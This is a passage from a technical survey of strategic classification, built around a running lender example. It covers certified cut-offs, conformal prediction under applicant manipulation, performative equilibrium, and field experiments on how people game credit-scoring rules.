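| Synthetic | 2,230 | 99% | over 99% |

Networks trained with a higher penalty for wrong acceptances made more errors at first, mostly wrong refusals. Their error fell quickly as people were able to move further, and reached zero on the synthetic data. With ordinary training, new correct acceptances and new wrong ones mostly cancelled out. Requiring a predicted probability of 90% instead of 50% for acceptance also helped, but less than raising the penalty.

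Replacing the tree with other models that fit the data almost perfectly gave similar results. But the last column of the table shows that the tree predicts unseen cases poorly, especially for the online courses, and agents who change their features create such cases. The features that people could "improve" in the income data also include a statistical weight from the census, and changing that cannot raise anyone's pay. The experiments therefore support caution if the true label is a fixed function of the features, but they don't show that real changes work this way.

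### Conservative rules and one-sided error

A learner with one-sided error may refuse qualified people but never accepts an unqualified one. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* connects this older idea to improvement. A class of rules is minimally consistent if, whenever some of its rules fit the records, one of them accepts only cases that all the others also accept. For the lender, that rule is the threshold of 62. B. K. Natarajan had shown that a class is learnable with one-sided error exactly when it is minimally consistent and has a finite VC dimension.

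The least rule accepts exactly the reports that every rule in the version space accepts, so minimal consistency means that the rule a certifying learner would use is in the hypothesis class. Thresholds have this property, but linear rules with two features do not, because their certain region can be a wedge. The learner can still publish the wedge, but that rule is outside its hypothesis class.

Sharma and Sun characterise the classes that a learner can learn for every population and every possible reach when it must publish a rule from the class. The class must have finite VC dimension, and every set of records with at least one negative case must have a least rule, which is a rule that fits the records and accepts only reports that every other fitting rule also accepts. Without a least rule, any rule the learner publishes accepts some report that another fitting rule refuses. If that other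 rule is the correct one, an unqualified agent who can move anywhere may move to that report and be accepted while still unqualified. A least rule isn't needed when the records include only positive cases, because nearly everyone is then probably qualified already and any rule that fits the records has a low average error.

This exception for all-positive records does not apply to certificates. Suppose there are three kinds of applicant, exactly one of which defaults, and the records contain only repayers of the first kind. The learner can accept the first two kinds and refuse the third, and its average error will probably be low because the second and third kinds must be rare. But one of those two kinds defaults, and the records don't determine which, so the learner can certify acceptances only for the first kind.

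Sharma and Sun also study an even simpler rule, which accepts only the exact features of past repayers. It works for any hypothesis class if enough repayers live close together. Suppose people can move by a distance $r$, and 100 balls of radius $r/2$ cover all repayers, with at least 1% of them in each. About 760 recorded repayers then give 95% confidence that every ball contains at least one of them, so every future repayer has an accepted report within reach. The amount of data required depends heavily on the number of features. If people are spread evenly over ten features, halving $r$ shrinks each ball's share about a thousandfold and increases the required data by about the same factor. This rule's error can only fall as people become able to move further, whereas under gaming a longer reach generally does harm.

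With noisy labels, the conservative approach can match the best possible error rate exactly, while ordinary learning only comes close. Sharma and Sun prove the exact match for linear rules, under conditions on the population, if each label is more likely to be right than wrong. Even so, if 10% of people with an accepted report default anyway, the lender cannot certify that any one of them will repay.

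They also give mistake bounds for learners that see one agent at a time on a graph. An ordinary majority vote can keep making mistakes forever. Suppose each candidate rule accepts all the neighbours of a node except one, and the exception differs from rule to rule. The majority accepts every neighbour, so an agent at the central node may move to the one that is truly unqualified. The learner observes that it made a mistake but not where the agent went, so it cannot eliminate any rule. It can avoid this problem by accepting a node only if at least a share $D/(D+1)$ of the surviving rules accept it, where $D$ is the largest number of neighbours of any node. With $N$ rules, the learner then makes at most $(D+1)\ln N$ mistakes, which is about 50 when $N=100$ and $D=10$. No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than $D-1$ mistakes on every such problem. If no rule is perfect, the bound is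 of order $D$ times the sum of $\log N$ and the best rule's number of mistakes.

Some of those 50 mistakes may be wrong acceptances. To certify acceptances, the learner would have to require unanimity among the rules. Its only mistakes would then be failures to accept qualified agents, but each might eliminate only one rule, so there could be as many as 99.

### Features that cause the label and features that only predict it

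Most real responses to a classifier mix gaming and improvement. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies when an evaluator can get people to choose the kind of effort it wants. In the paper's classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. The teacher sees only the test and homework marks and decides how much each one counts.

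Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 units to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 units to both. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark alone, but matching an hour of it takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so the teacher can choose weights that make studying the best use of the student's time. If studying added only 1 unit to each mark, matching an hour of it would take 40 minutes in total, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make the student study.

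Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such scheme can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. However, the teacher has to know how effort turns into marks, and a certificate would require that knowledge to be correct for every student, including the one who is best at cheating. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers, where agents only need to pass, and to agents who may not fully understand the classifier or which features affect which.

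Miller and colleagues show that it is hard to design a rule that makes people improve without knowing which variables influence which. Suppose a procedure could always find such a rule when one exists. Someone who knew which variables are directly linked, but not the direction of influence, could find the direction of each link by using the procedure once per link. Records of past behaviour generally do not reveal these directions, so designing for improvement requires experiments or outside knowledge.

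A classifier can sometimes use features that do not cause the label and still lead people to improve. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the rule uses only an effect of the label, but people still improve because changing that feature together with a real cause takes less effort than changing it alone. The evaluator therefore has to know how much effort different changes take, as well as which features are causes.

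Another problem is that the learner may not observe every cause of the label. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies a label that depends on visible causal features and a hidden variable. Other visible features predict the label only because the hidden variable affects them too. In the paper's example, income may affect whether someone repays, while education may predict repayment only because socioeconomic background affects both.

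Suppose borrowers whose families would help in an emergency can repay a loan with an income of 50, and everyone else needs 60. The lender sees incomes but not families, so it can't tell who will repay between 50 and 60. If it accepts incomes of 60 or more and everyone in between can raise their income to 60, it makes no errors. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that if the region where the hidden variable matters is narrow enough for people to cross, a rule that uses only causal features reaches zero error, and its error stays at zero if people later become willing to move further. This works for the same reason as accepting from 62, except that more records would not shrink the disputed region here.

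In simulations, the best rule used the non-causal feature when people could move only a little, but not when they could move far enough. A rule tuned to short moves did badly when people moved further than expected. If the hidden variable matters everywhere, zero error is impossible. In that case, a causal rule fitted to old data still has bounded average loss after people respond, but rules that also use the other features have no such bound.

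### What the lender has to know about each feature

Gaming only requires the true rule to be right about people's original features, but improvement also requires it to be right about people who reached a score because the lender rewards it. Miller and colleagues call a true rule of this kind the strongest possible causal assumption, because the features then cause the label and determine it completely. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* similarly assumes, in its probabilistic model, that a person's chance of repaying depends on their current features and not on how they got them. Under this assumption, the most accurate cut-off on a single score lies between the best one for people who never change their score and the best one for people who only game. The lender cannot check the assumption in its records, because the people in them had not yet responded to the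 rule.

If some changes are real and others are not, the lender can combine the two kinds of certificate. Let $G(z)$ contain every set of features that someone who shows the report $z$ might really have once all gaming is undone. Real improvements count as part of those features. The lender can certify an acceptance at $z$ if

$$h(w)=1\quad\text{for all } h\in V \text{ and all } w\in G(z).$$

The true rule is in $V$ and the person's real features are in $G(z)$, so the acceptance is correct. If nobody games, $G(z)$ contains only $z$, and the lender needs no buffer. If every change is gaming, $G(z)$ contains all the original features from which someone could have reached $z$, and the lender needs the full buffer.

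The lender therefore has to know how far an applicant can change each feature without changing their true label. Suppose an applicant can gain up to 3 points by paying off debt, which makes them a better borrower, and up to 2 points by no longer switching banks, which does not. The lender then needs a buffer of only 2 points. The table shows the cut-off for different numbers of gameable points when applicants can gain 5 points in total.

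| Points that can be gamed | Cut-off | Original scores accepted | Original scores deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 57 or more | none |
| 2 | 64 | 59 or more | none |
| 3 | 65 | 60 or more | 59 |
| 4 | 66 | 61 or more | 59 and 60 |
| 5 | 67 | 62 or more | 59 to 61 |

The lender could also drop the information about switching banks from its rule. But its hypothesis class might then contain no rule that is right about everyone, in which case the lender could not certify any decision.

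If the lender underestimates gaming, some certificates will be false. Suppose it accepts scores of 64 and above because it believes people can game only 2 points, but they can game all 5. People who start at 59, 60 or 61 can get a certificate without improving, and those who started below the true threshold will default.

If the lender overestimates gaming, its certificates remain correct, but fewer people improve. Suppose it sets the cut-off at 67 even though every gain would be real. It then correctly refuses the people at 57 and 58, who don't improve and would default. With a cut-off of 62, they would have improved and repaid their loans.

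## Guarantees in probability: conformal prediction with strategic agents

Most of the certificates so far require some rule in the hypothesis class to be right about everyone, and real credit data do not satisfy this. Conformal prediction does not need this assumption. The learner gives each person a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For the lender, the set can be "will repay", "will default" or both. The lender can accept people with the first set, refuse people with the second, and defer people who get both labels.

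### How split conformal prediction works

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version of conformal prediction called split conformal prediction. The learner divides its records in two, fits any model to the first part, and uses the second part to measure how far off the model tends to be.

Suppose people now sometimes default at high scores too, and the lender's model estimates that someone with a score of $x$ repays with probability $x$%. For each held-out borrower, the lender computes how strange the outcome was. The strangeness $s(x,y)$ is $x$ for someone who defaulted and $100-x$ for someone who repaid, so a default at 80 has a strangeness of 80. (The usual name is nonconformity score.) With $n$ held-out borrowers and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the lender sorts these values and takes the one at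 position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ from the bottom as its limit $\hat q$. A new applicant's set contains every label that would not be stranger than the limit:

$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le \hat q\}.$$

With 99 held-out borrowers and a target of 90%, the limit is the 90th smallest value. Suppose this value is 61, from a borrower who defaulted with a score of 61, and the nine larger values come from defaulters with higher scores. The set then excludes "will default" for scores of 62 and above, and "will repay" for scores of 38 and below. Borrowers who score from 39 to 61 get both labels, and the lender accepts those who score 62 or higher.

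The proof assumes that the new applicant comes from the same population as the held-out borrowers. Her strangeness is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her set contains the true label. The argument works for any model, although a bad one leads to larger sets.

### Applicants who respond to the sets

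Suppose 1,000 people apply. Of these, 100 have scores of 62 or more and will default, so their sets are wrong. Another 200 start with scores between 57 and 61, and 80 of them will default. At those scores, their sets contain both labels and cannot be wrong, so conformal coverage is 90% before anyone moves. But these 200 can raise their scores to 62, and all do. Their sets then contain only "will repay", which is wrong for the 80 who will default. Conformal coverage falls to 82%, and the sets are wrong for 40% of those who raised their scores.

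The lender might try to fix this by recalibrating on people who have already responded. The defaulters who climbed now have a strangeness of 62, so the limit rises to 62 and the cut-off to 63. The next applicants aim for 63. If each new batch resembles the first apart from these moves, the cut-off rises by one point per round until it reaches 67. The defaulter who started at 61 can't reach 67 and stays at 61, so the 90th smallest value is 61 again. The cut-off falls back to 62, and the cycle repeats forever.

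### Calibrating against every response

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, avoid this chase by working out in advance how people might respond. The learner lists a set $\mathcal D$ of possible responses, each a function $\Delta$ that turns original features into a report. It then replaces the strangeness of each held-out case with the largest value that any of these responses would produce,

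$$S_i=\sup_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}s(\Delta(X_i),Y_i),$$

and takes the limit from these values as before. The ranking argument still works, and it gives

$$\Pr\bigl[\,Y\in C(\Delta(X))\ \text{for all } \Delta\in\mathcal D\,\bigr]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The method assumes that every change is gaming, so $Y$ stays the same. Responses can come from the usual model of benefit minus cost, or from a simulation in which agents try a few random changes at each step and keep the best. Csillag and colleagues advise including weaker responses too, down to no change.

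People respond to the limit, but the learner needs their responses to compute it. The theorem requires a list that does not depend on the final limit, and the learner can meet this requirement by including the response to every limit it might end up with. For some cut-off, a future defaulter at $x$ would climb to $x+5$, so the lender adds 5 to the strangeness of each defaulter. It does not change the repayers' values, because climbing only makes repayment look less strange. The limit becomes 66 and the lender accepts from 67, the same cut-off as with the buffer. Only the 100 future defaulters who start at 62 or above can get in, so conformal coverage returns to 90%.

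The 90% is also an average over the held-out samples that the lender might have drawn. A second theorem applies to the particular limit the lender computed. With 1,000 held-out cases, it gives conformal coverage of at least 86% with 95% confidence.

If the learner misjudges the response, conformal coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between the true response and the closest one on the list. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. When responses involve no chance, this average is the share of people whose report the learner predicted wrongly. Suppose applicants can gain 7 points instead of 5, which lets in the 80 people at 60 and 61. The bound then guarantees 82% coverage. If 32 of the 80 default, average coverage falls by three points, to about 87%. The same mistake could make individual certificates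 false.

However, the bound does not account for how close a wrong prediction was. If everyone ended up a fraction of a point away from where the learner expected, the bound would guarantee nothing. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend adding some randomness to the modelled responses.

They tested the method on nine datasets with simulated agents who try to remove an unwanted label from their prediction set, such as spammers trying to exclude "spam". The table shows five of the datasets, with a target of 90% and the benefit-minus-cost response. The "retrained model" had been fitted repeatedly to data that the simulated agents altered.

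| Data | Standard method | Standard method, retrained model | Corrected limit | Extra labels per set with the corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student dropout | 57% | 76% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Spam | 15% | 40% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Online shoppers | 44% | 64% | 89% | 0.14 |
| Credit default, Taiwan | 77% | 75% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Income above $50,000 | 37% | 60% | 89% | 1.65 |

The corrected limit restores conformal coverage, but it sometimes makes the prediction sets too large to be useful. The income data have only two labels, so an average increase of 1.65 in set size means that most of the larger sets contained both. Starting from the retrained model reduced this increase to 0.99. A set containing both labels gives a reviewer little help because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, a prediction set does not show which of its labels is more credible.

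Another experiment varied how much effort agents made. The guarantee held when they made less effort than the learner had planned for. It generally failed when they made more, unless the learner had already planned for so much effort that further steps hardly changed the reports. The retrained model produced smaller sets, but they depended more on a correct model of the agents' response.

### Performative prediction and equilibrium

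The learner could wait until its rule and the population stop changing, instead of preparing for every response. This is a central idea in performative prediction, the study of predictions that influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this influence with a map $D$ that assigns to each rule $f$ the population $D(f)$ that results from using it. Strategic classification is a special case. The map also covers changes in outcomes, as when a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

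A rule $f^*$ is performatively stable, or at equilibrium, if retraining on the population it produces gives the same rule back:

$$f^*\in\arg\min_{f}\ \mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim D(f^*)}\bigl[\ell(f(X),Y)\bigr].$$

Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate $\theta$ for a group of borrowers, and the rate that results is $a+L\theta$, with $a=10\%$ and $L=0.5$. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. If it then predicts 15%, the default rate rises to 17.5%. If it keeps predicting the last observed rate, its predictions approach 20%, where they would be correct, and each round halves the remaining distance. If $L$ were 1, the actual rate would stay ten points above the prediction until nearly everyone defaulted.

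Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, define the sensitivity $L$ for rules in general, using total variation and some distance $d$ between rules:

$$\mathrm{TV}\bigl(D(f),D(g)\bigr)\le L\cdot d(f,g).$$

The value of $L$ depends on how distance is measured, so a limit of 1 is meaningful only for a suitable measure, such as the difference between two predicted probabilities. In one of their examples, a loan changes the borrower's chance of repaying by $\lambda$, and the density of applicants is at most $B$ at any score on a scale from 0 to 1. Then $L=\lambda B$, which is 0.4 when $\lambda=0.1$ and $B=4$.

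An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable rule has the highest loss when each rule is judged on the population it produces. There may also be no equilibrium, as with the lender whose cut-off cycles from 62 to 67. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that a learner can get around this by choosing at random among the models that a suitable learning algorithm produced over time. The mixture is approximately stable however people respond. Stability here means only that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same data, which is much weaker than guaranteeing a correct decision.

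### What sensitivity costs in data

Mahrous and Di Pietro want prediction sets that contain the true label with probability $1-\alpha$ at equilibrium. Their learner retrains over several rounds, each time on people who responded to the previous rule. It then averages the later rules, deploys the average, and calibrates on a fresh sample of people who respond to the deployed rule. If that rule is within a distance $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium, conformal coverage at equilibrium is at least $1-\alpha-L\epsilon$. With a target of 90%, $L=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.04$, the guaranteed coverage is 88%.

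Two groups of borrowers with $L=1$ show why the guarantee requires $L$ below 1. In the first, the default rate is always very slightly higher than the bank's prediction, up to a maximum of nearly 100%. In the second, it is always very slightly lower, down to nearly zero. At equilibrium almost everyone defaults in the first group and almost everyone repays in the second, so the correct sets are opposites. But if the gap between default rate and prediction is small enough compared with $1/n$, no sample of $n$ borrowers can reliably tell the bank which group it has, so the only safe set contains both labels. The theorem rules out a useful guarantee that holds for every population with $L\ge 1$, although a particular population may be easy to predict.

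Below 1, feedback magnifies errors by a limited factor. The bank's equilibrium default rate is $a/(1-L)$. If the bank's estimate of $a$ is off by $\delta$, its estimate of the equilibrium is off by $\delta/(1-L)$. At $L=0.7$, an error of one percentage point grows to 3.3. The bank has to estimate $a$ 3.3 times as precisely to make up for this, and because statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it needs about 11 times as much data:

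$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}=\frac{1}{0.3^2}\approx 11.$$

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method with informative sets can avoid this growth in the worst case. Their method matches this growth rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss function is smooth and curved enough. Under weaker conditions on the loss, their bound grows with $1/(1-L)^3$, which means about 37 times as much data at $L=0.7$.

These factors describe how the required sample grows, not its exact size. In one simulation, the sample needed to come within two percentage points of the target was about $107/(1-L)^2+97$, or 204 cases without feedback and 1,286 at $L=0.7$, about six times as many. In a test on real credit data with simulated manipulation, the ordinary method fell well below its 90% target as manipulation got stronger. The new method stayed close to the target but gave wider intervals.

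The lender can't simply adopt this method, for two reasons. The first is that its applicants stop exactly at the cut-off. If scores are continuous, any change in the cut-off moves the whole cluster to a new score. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is then at least the cluster's share of the population, however small the change, so no finite $L$ exists. Mahrous and Di Pietro derive $L$ from how quickly best responses change with the rule, but under total variation this works only if the reports are also spread out smoothly. In their worked example, agents on both sides of the line shift their features by the same amount, so no cluster forms.

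The other reason is that $D(f)$ depends on the predictor but not on the limit, which the learner calculates last. Loan applicants care about the lender's cut-off, which comes from that limit, so a new limit leads them to change their behavior again after calibration.

Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that Csillag and colleagues' prediction sets may be unnecessarily large because they allow for responses that never occur at equilibrium. This criticism is fair when the system reaches equilibrium, but the lender's cut-off never settles, so the lender has more reason to accept the larger sets.

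### Ninety percent of whom?

Even when the 90% is correct, it is an average over all applicants. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants start with scores between 62 and 66, and 60 of them will default. With the corrected cut-off of 67, all 200 raise their scores to 67 and get the set "will repay". That set is wrong for 30% of them, even though conformal coverage over all applicants is exactly 90%. Mahrous and Di Pietro list the same limitation for their own guarantee, which holds only on average across the population.

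Barber and colleagues make the same point with patients. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25. A 95% guarantee at each possible set of features would be better, but they restate a known result that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without assumptions about the population. If the feature is continuous, such as exact income, the data almost certainly contain nobody with the new applicant's income, so they can't rule out that people with exactly this income behave differently from everyone else. A method that guarantees 95% coverage at each exact income has to allow for this, and for numerical outcomes its intervals have infinite expected length.

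A reliable learner avoids the problem because its hypothesis class links people with different features. Conformal prediction makes no such assumption.

The conformal guarantee assumes that new applicants resemble the held-out ones apart from the modelled responses. If the population changes in other ways, coverage may fall below its target. Certificates avoid this risk as long as the true rule stays the same.

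A weaker goal is 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Barber and colleagues prove that this is essentially as hard as 99.5% coverage over the whole population. Roughly speaking, if the prediction sets were wrong for more than 0.5% of people, a subgroup of 10% that included all those people would have more than 5% of its sets wrong.

The learner can do better if it fixes a limited collection of groups in advance, such as men under 25. It calibrates separately for each group and uses the largest limit where groups overlap. The resulting sets are useful if the collection's VC dimension is small compared with the number of records. Csillag and colleagues extend calibration by group to strategic agents, but they define the groups by original features. In practice, the lender therefore needs groups that people cannot join by faking their features.

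They also offer a version that calibrates separately for each true label. The lender could then promise that at most 10% of future defaulters get a set without "will default". Defaulters could still make up more than 10% of the people accepted. If 1,000 future defaulters apply and only 200 repayers are accepted, the lender could accept 100 defaulters and still keep the promise, though a third of the 300 accepted applicants would default.

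An accepted applicant or an auditor would want a guarantee for people who received the same decision on the same report. The score has only 101 values, so the impossibility result for continuous features does not apply. Without gaming, the lender could calibrate each score separately, with at least nine held-out borrowers per score for a target of 90%. With gaming, it also has to consider what people's scores were before they changed them. If it gave both labels to everyone who reports a 67, the cut-off would become 68, and people who could reach 68 would raise their scores to that instead.

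The promise can hold at the cut-off only if at most 10% of the people who end up there will default. If everyone who can reach the cut-off does so, these are the people whose original scores were at the cut-off or up to five points below it. The lender can use held-out original scores to look for such a cut-off, provided it knows how far people can raise their scores and allows for the possibility that the best-looking cut-off looks good by chance. For a certificate, the permitted share is zero, which is why it also needs assumptions about the true rule.

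## Whether the assumptions about agents hold

The lender's certificates depend on different assumptions about applicants, so evidence about real people can undermine one without affecting the others. The certificate for accepting scores of 67 or more holds as long as applicants move by no more than 5 points. The certificate for accepting scores above a cut-off of 62 holds only if everyone who raises their score stops at exactly 62. The certificate for refusing scores of 58 or less holds only if people who would repay don't move into that range.

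### How far people can move

A learner that doesn't know people's reach can try to infer it from their responses. Lechner, Urner and Ben-David (2023), in *Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations*, study a university that publishes new admission criteria every year but has to wait several years to see who graduates. It starts with one labelled sample of original features. After that it sees only reports without outcomes, each batch a response to the latest rule. Agents need not choose the best response. It is enough that people who can reach an accepted report go to one, and that everyone else stays put. If the rules are thresholds and everyone can move by the same unknown distance, a fixed number of rounds brings the learner within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible strategic loss in the realizable case. Otherwise it needs about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds. (Their loss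 also counts people who have to move to get accepted.)

The lender could do something similar by counting applicants. Suppose about 1% of people start at each score, so 39% of its original sample is at 62 or above. After it publishes a cut-off of 62, 44% of new applicants show at least 62. The lender would see this extra 5% if everyone could gain 5 points, but also if half of all applicants could gain 10 points and the other half none. The result for thresholds rules out the second case by assuming that everyone can move the same distance. If the lender makes the same assumption and is wrong, half of the applicants at 57 and 58 can reach a cut-off of 67, get a certificate and default.

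People do seem to differ a lot. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020) measured the cost of gaming in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Some lenders there base credit decisions on how applicants use their phones, so the researchers built an app that collects the same kind of data. In some weeks participants got a flat payment, which showed their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. A reward of one US cent per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, while the same reward for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

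Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. If every point takes the same effort to gain and applicants at the 10th percentile could gain 4 points, those at the 90th could gain 10, and a buffer of 10 would still be too small for some of the top tenth. A certificate has to cover the largest gain anyone could make, which is the hardest figure to estimate. To limit noise, Björkegren and colleagues shrank each person's unexplained deviation from the average to 0.5% of its estimated size before estimating how ability varies. This is reasonable for a rule meant to do well on average, but it hides the people who are unusually good at gaming, who matter most for a certificate.

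A lender that can't run such an experiment could ask experts. The researchers asked 177 people, from PhDs and research assistants to online workers in the US, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs but were generally too low. Underestimating costs is safer for a certificate than overestimating them, because it makes the buffer wider than necessary.

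The experiment provides evidence only about behaviour. None of its rules could have supported a certificate, since a three-feature rule for predicting income explained only about 2% of the variation between people.

### What people know about the rule

The standard model also assumes that agents know the rule. Many lenders keep theirs secret, but people try to work it out. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project that collected data from the public to reconstruct SCHUFA's formula while it was still secret. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the Kenyan paper, cites a press report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a phone lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

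Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the increase in error when agents respond to their own estimate $\hat f$ instead of the real rule $f$:

$$\mathrm{POP}=\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f,f).$$

The first argument is the rule the learner uses, and the second is the one agents respond to. A small mistake in the estimate can have a large effect, because people who move gather at the cut-off they believe in. Suppose the lender accepts from 67 and applicants believe the cut-off is 66. The two rules disagree only about a score of 66, but people from 62 to 65 climb to 66, and people already at 66 stay there. The lender defers all of them, although it would have accepted them all if they had known the real cut-off. The certified acceptances are still correct, but someone who starts at 61 also shows a 66, so a reviewer can no longer assume that deferred applicants show their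 original scores.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision changes in this way the enlargement set. They prove that secrecy raises the error rate if this set's share of the population is more than twice the error rate under an open rule. Everyone in the set gets opposite decisions under secrecy and openness, so one of the two decisions is wrong. Suppose the open rule is wrong about 1% of people and the set contains 5%. Secrecy then corrects at most 1% of decisions and makes at least 4% wrong. Secrecy can also lower the error rate, if wrong guesses about the rule mostly keep out unqualified people. In experiments with loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections.

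In the Kenya experiment, predictions were more accurate when participants could not see the formula. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some saw the formula, and others saw only the goal. Disclosing the formula raised the prediction error of standard rules by 23%, while rules designed to withstand manipulation limited the increase to 9.3%. The standard errors are about 6 and 4 percentage points, respectively, with a few hundred participant-weeks per condition. Each challenge lasted only a week, so participants had little time to work out a hidden formula.

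Participants who saw only the goal often guessed wrong. The income rule rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts, but compared with normal weeks, this group made about 7 fewer calls and sent about 14 more texts. Those who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts. These averages are too noisy to be statistically significant, but moving in the wrong direction can make a certified refusal wrong, as with the earlier applicant who closed two credit cards. A lender with a secret rule should therefore certify refusals only up to 53, as the stability certificate does.

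*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* gives worst-case bounds for learners that see one agent at a time. If people who cannot get accepted may move anyway, the learner can make about $k_{\text{in}}$ times as many mistakes, where $k_{\text{in}}$ is the largest number of starting points from which people could make the same report. For the lender, $k_{\text{in}}$ is 11. If agents also have to guess the current rule from earlier ones, and they give each rule $\gamma$ times as much weight as the next one, mistakes can increase by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$.

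A learner can also disclose part of the truth. *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, by Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, lets agents assign a probability to each rule that the learner might be using. In one example, scores are uniform between 0 and 2, people at 1.9 or above are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, and moving costs 1 per unit. If agents know that the cut-off is 2, everyone who starts at 1 or above is accepted, and 45% of decisions are wrong. Suppose instead they believe that the cut-off is 1.8 with probability 90% and 2 with probability 10%. People who start below 1.8 go no further than 1.8, because the last 0.2 costs more than an extra 10% chance of acceptance is worth. People between 1.8 and 1.9 stay put for the same reason. Only qualified people move to the actual cut-off of 2, so every decision is correct.

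This result depends on the agents' exact beliefs. If they gave the higher cut-off a probability of just over 20%, everyone from 1 up would move to 2 again. A certificate has to hold whatever the agent believes, so it cannot rely on this effect.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, use a set of possible rules instead of probabilities. The learner announces the set, which includes the real rule, and agents move only if they can reach a report that every rule in the set accepts. Suppose the lender announces that its cut-off is somewhere from 62 to 67, and secretly uses 62. Cautious applicants aim for 67, which nobody below 62 can reach. So those who start from 57 to 61 don't move, and the lender accepts exactly those who started at 62 or above.

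A public cut-off of 67 accepts the same people as the secret one if they all raise their scores to 67. The secret cut-off has the advantage of also accepting qualified people who don't manage to do so. But it accepts anyone at 57 who raises their score to 62 in the hope that this is enough, which wouldn't work against the public cut-off. With several features, ambiguity about the rule can make decisions more accurate than they would be if nobody changed their features, because the region that several linear rules all accept can have corners that no single linear rule can reproduce. All of this assumes that applicants would rather make the extra effort to be sure of acceptance than take a chance.

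### How precisely people respond

Even people who know the rule often respond badly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people in the US to advise a family member on how to spend ten hours on a college application that an AI system would assess. Everyone saw an accurate chart of how much each part counted. Each hour spent on a part raised its score by 5 points for the first four hours, 2.5 for the next four and 1 after that. The table shows how many participants found the best way to divide the hours.

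| Parts of the application | Weights | Best answer | All time on one part | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four | Similar | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two | Unequal | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four | Unequal | 1 | 1 | 22 |

With unequal weights, participants on average spent too little time on the most important part, by about two hours when there were two parts and four hours when there were four. In the four-part version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the least important part, a LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted. Participants earned an hourly rate for a hypothetical task, so real applicants may try harder.

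Mistakes of this kind do not make the buffer too small. An applicant who spends ten hours badly gains fewer points than one who spends them well, so a lender that calculates reach from the best use of an applicant's time has allowed for both.

In the theoretical model of Ebrahimi and colleagues, an agent who misjudges the classifier's weights also misjudges where the decision boundary is. Some agents then stop short of the boundary or give up, while others go too far or move when they were already past it. These mistakes can hurt a firm if they keep out more qualified applicants than unqualified ones.

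*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) derives similar errors from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Some people feel the effort of moving more strongly than the benefit, so they give up. If the learner has raised its cut-off to allow for moves they never make, it rejects qualified people, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence. Under-defence occurs when people move further than a rational agent would because they overrate their chances or strongly fear rejection.

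Raising a score further than necessary doesn't change the decision if there is only one cut-off. The danger comes from applicants who raise their scores even though the loan isn't worth the cost. Someone at 61 who spends 2.4 to get a loan worth 2 can reach 67 and receive a certificate. So even the buffer relies on applicants being rational, unless nobody can gain more than 5 points, however much they spend.

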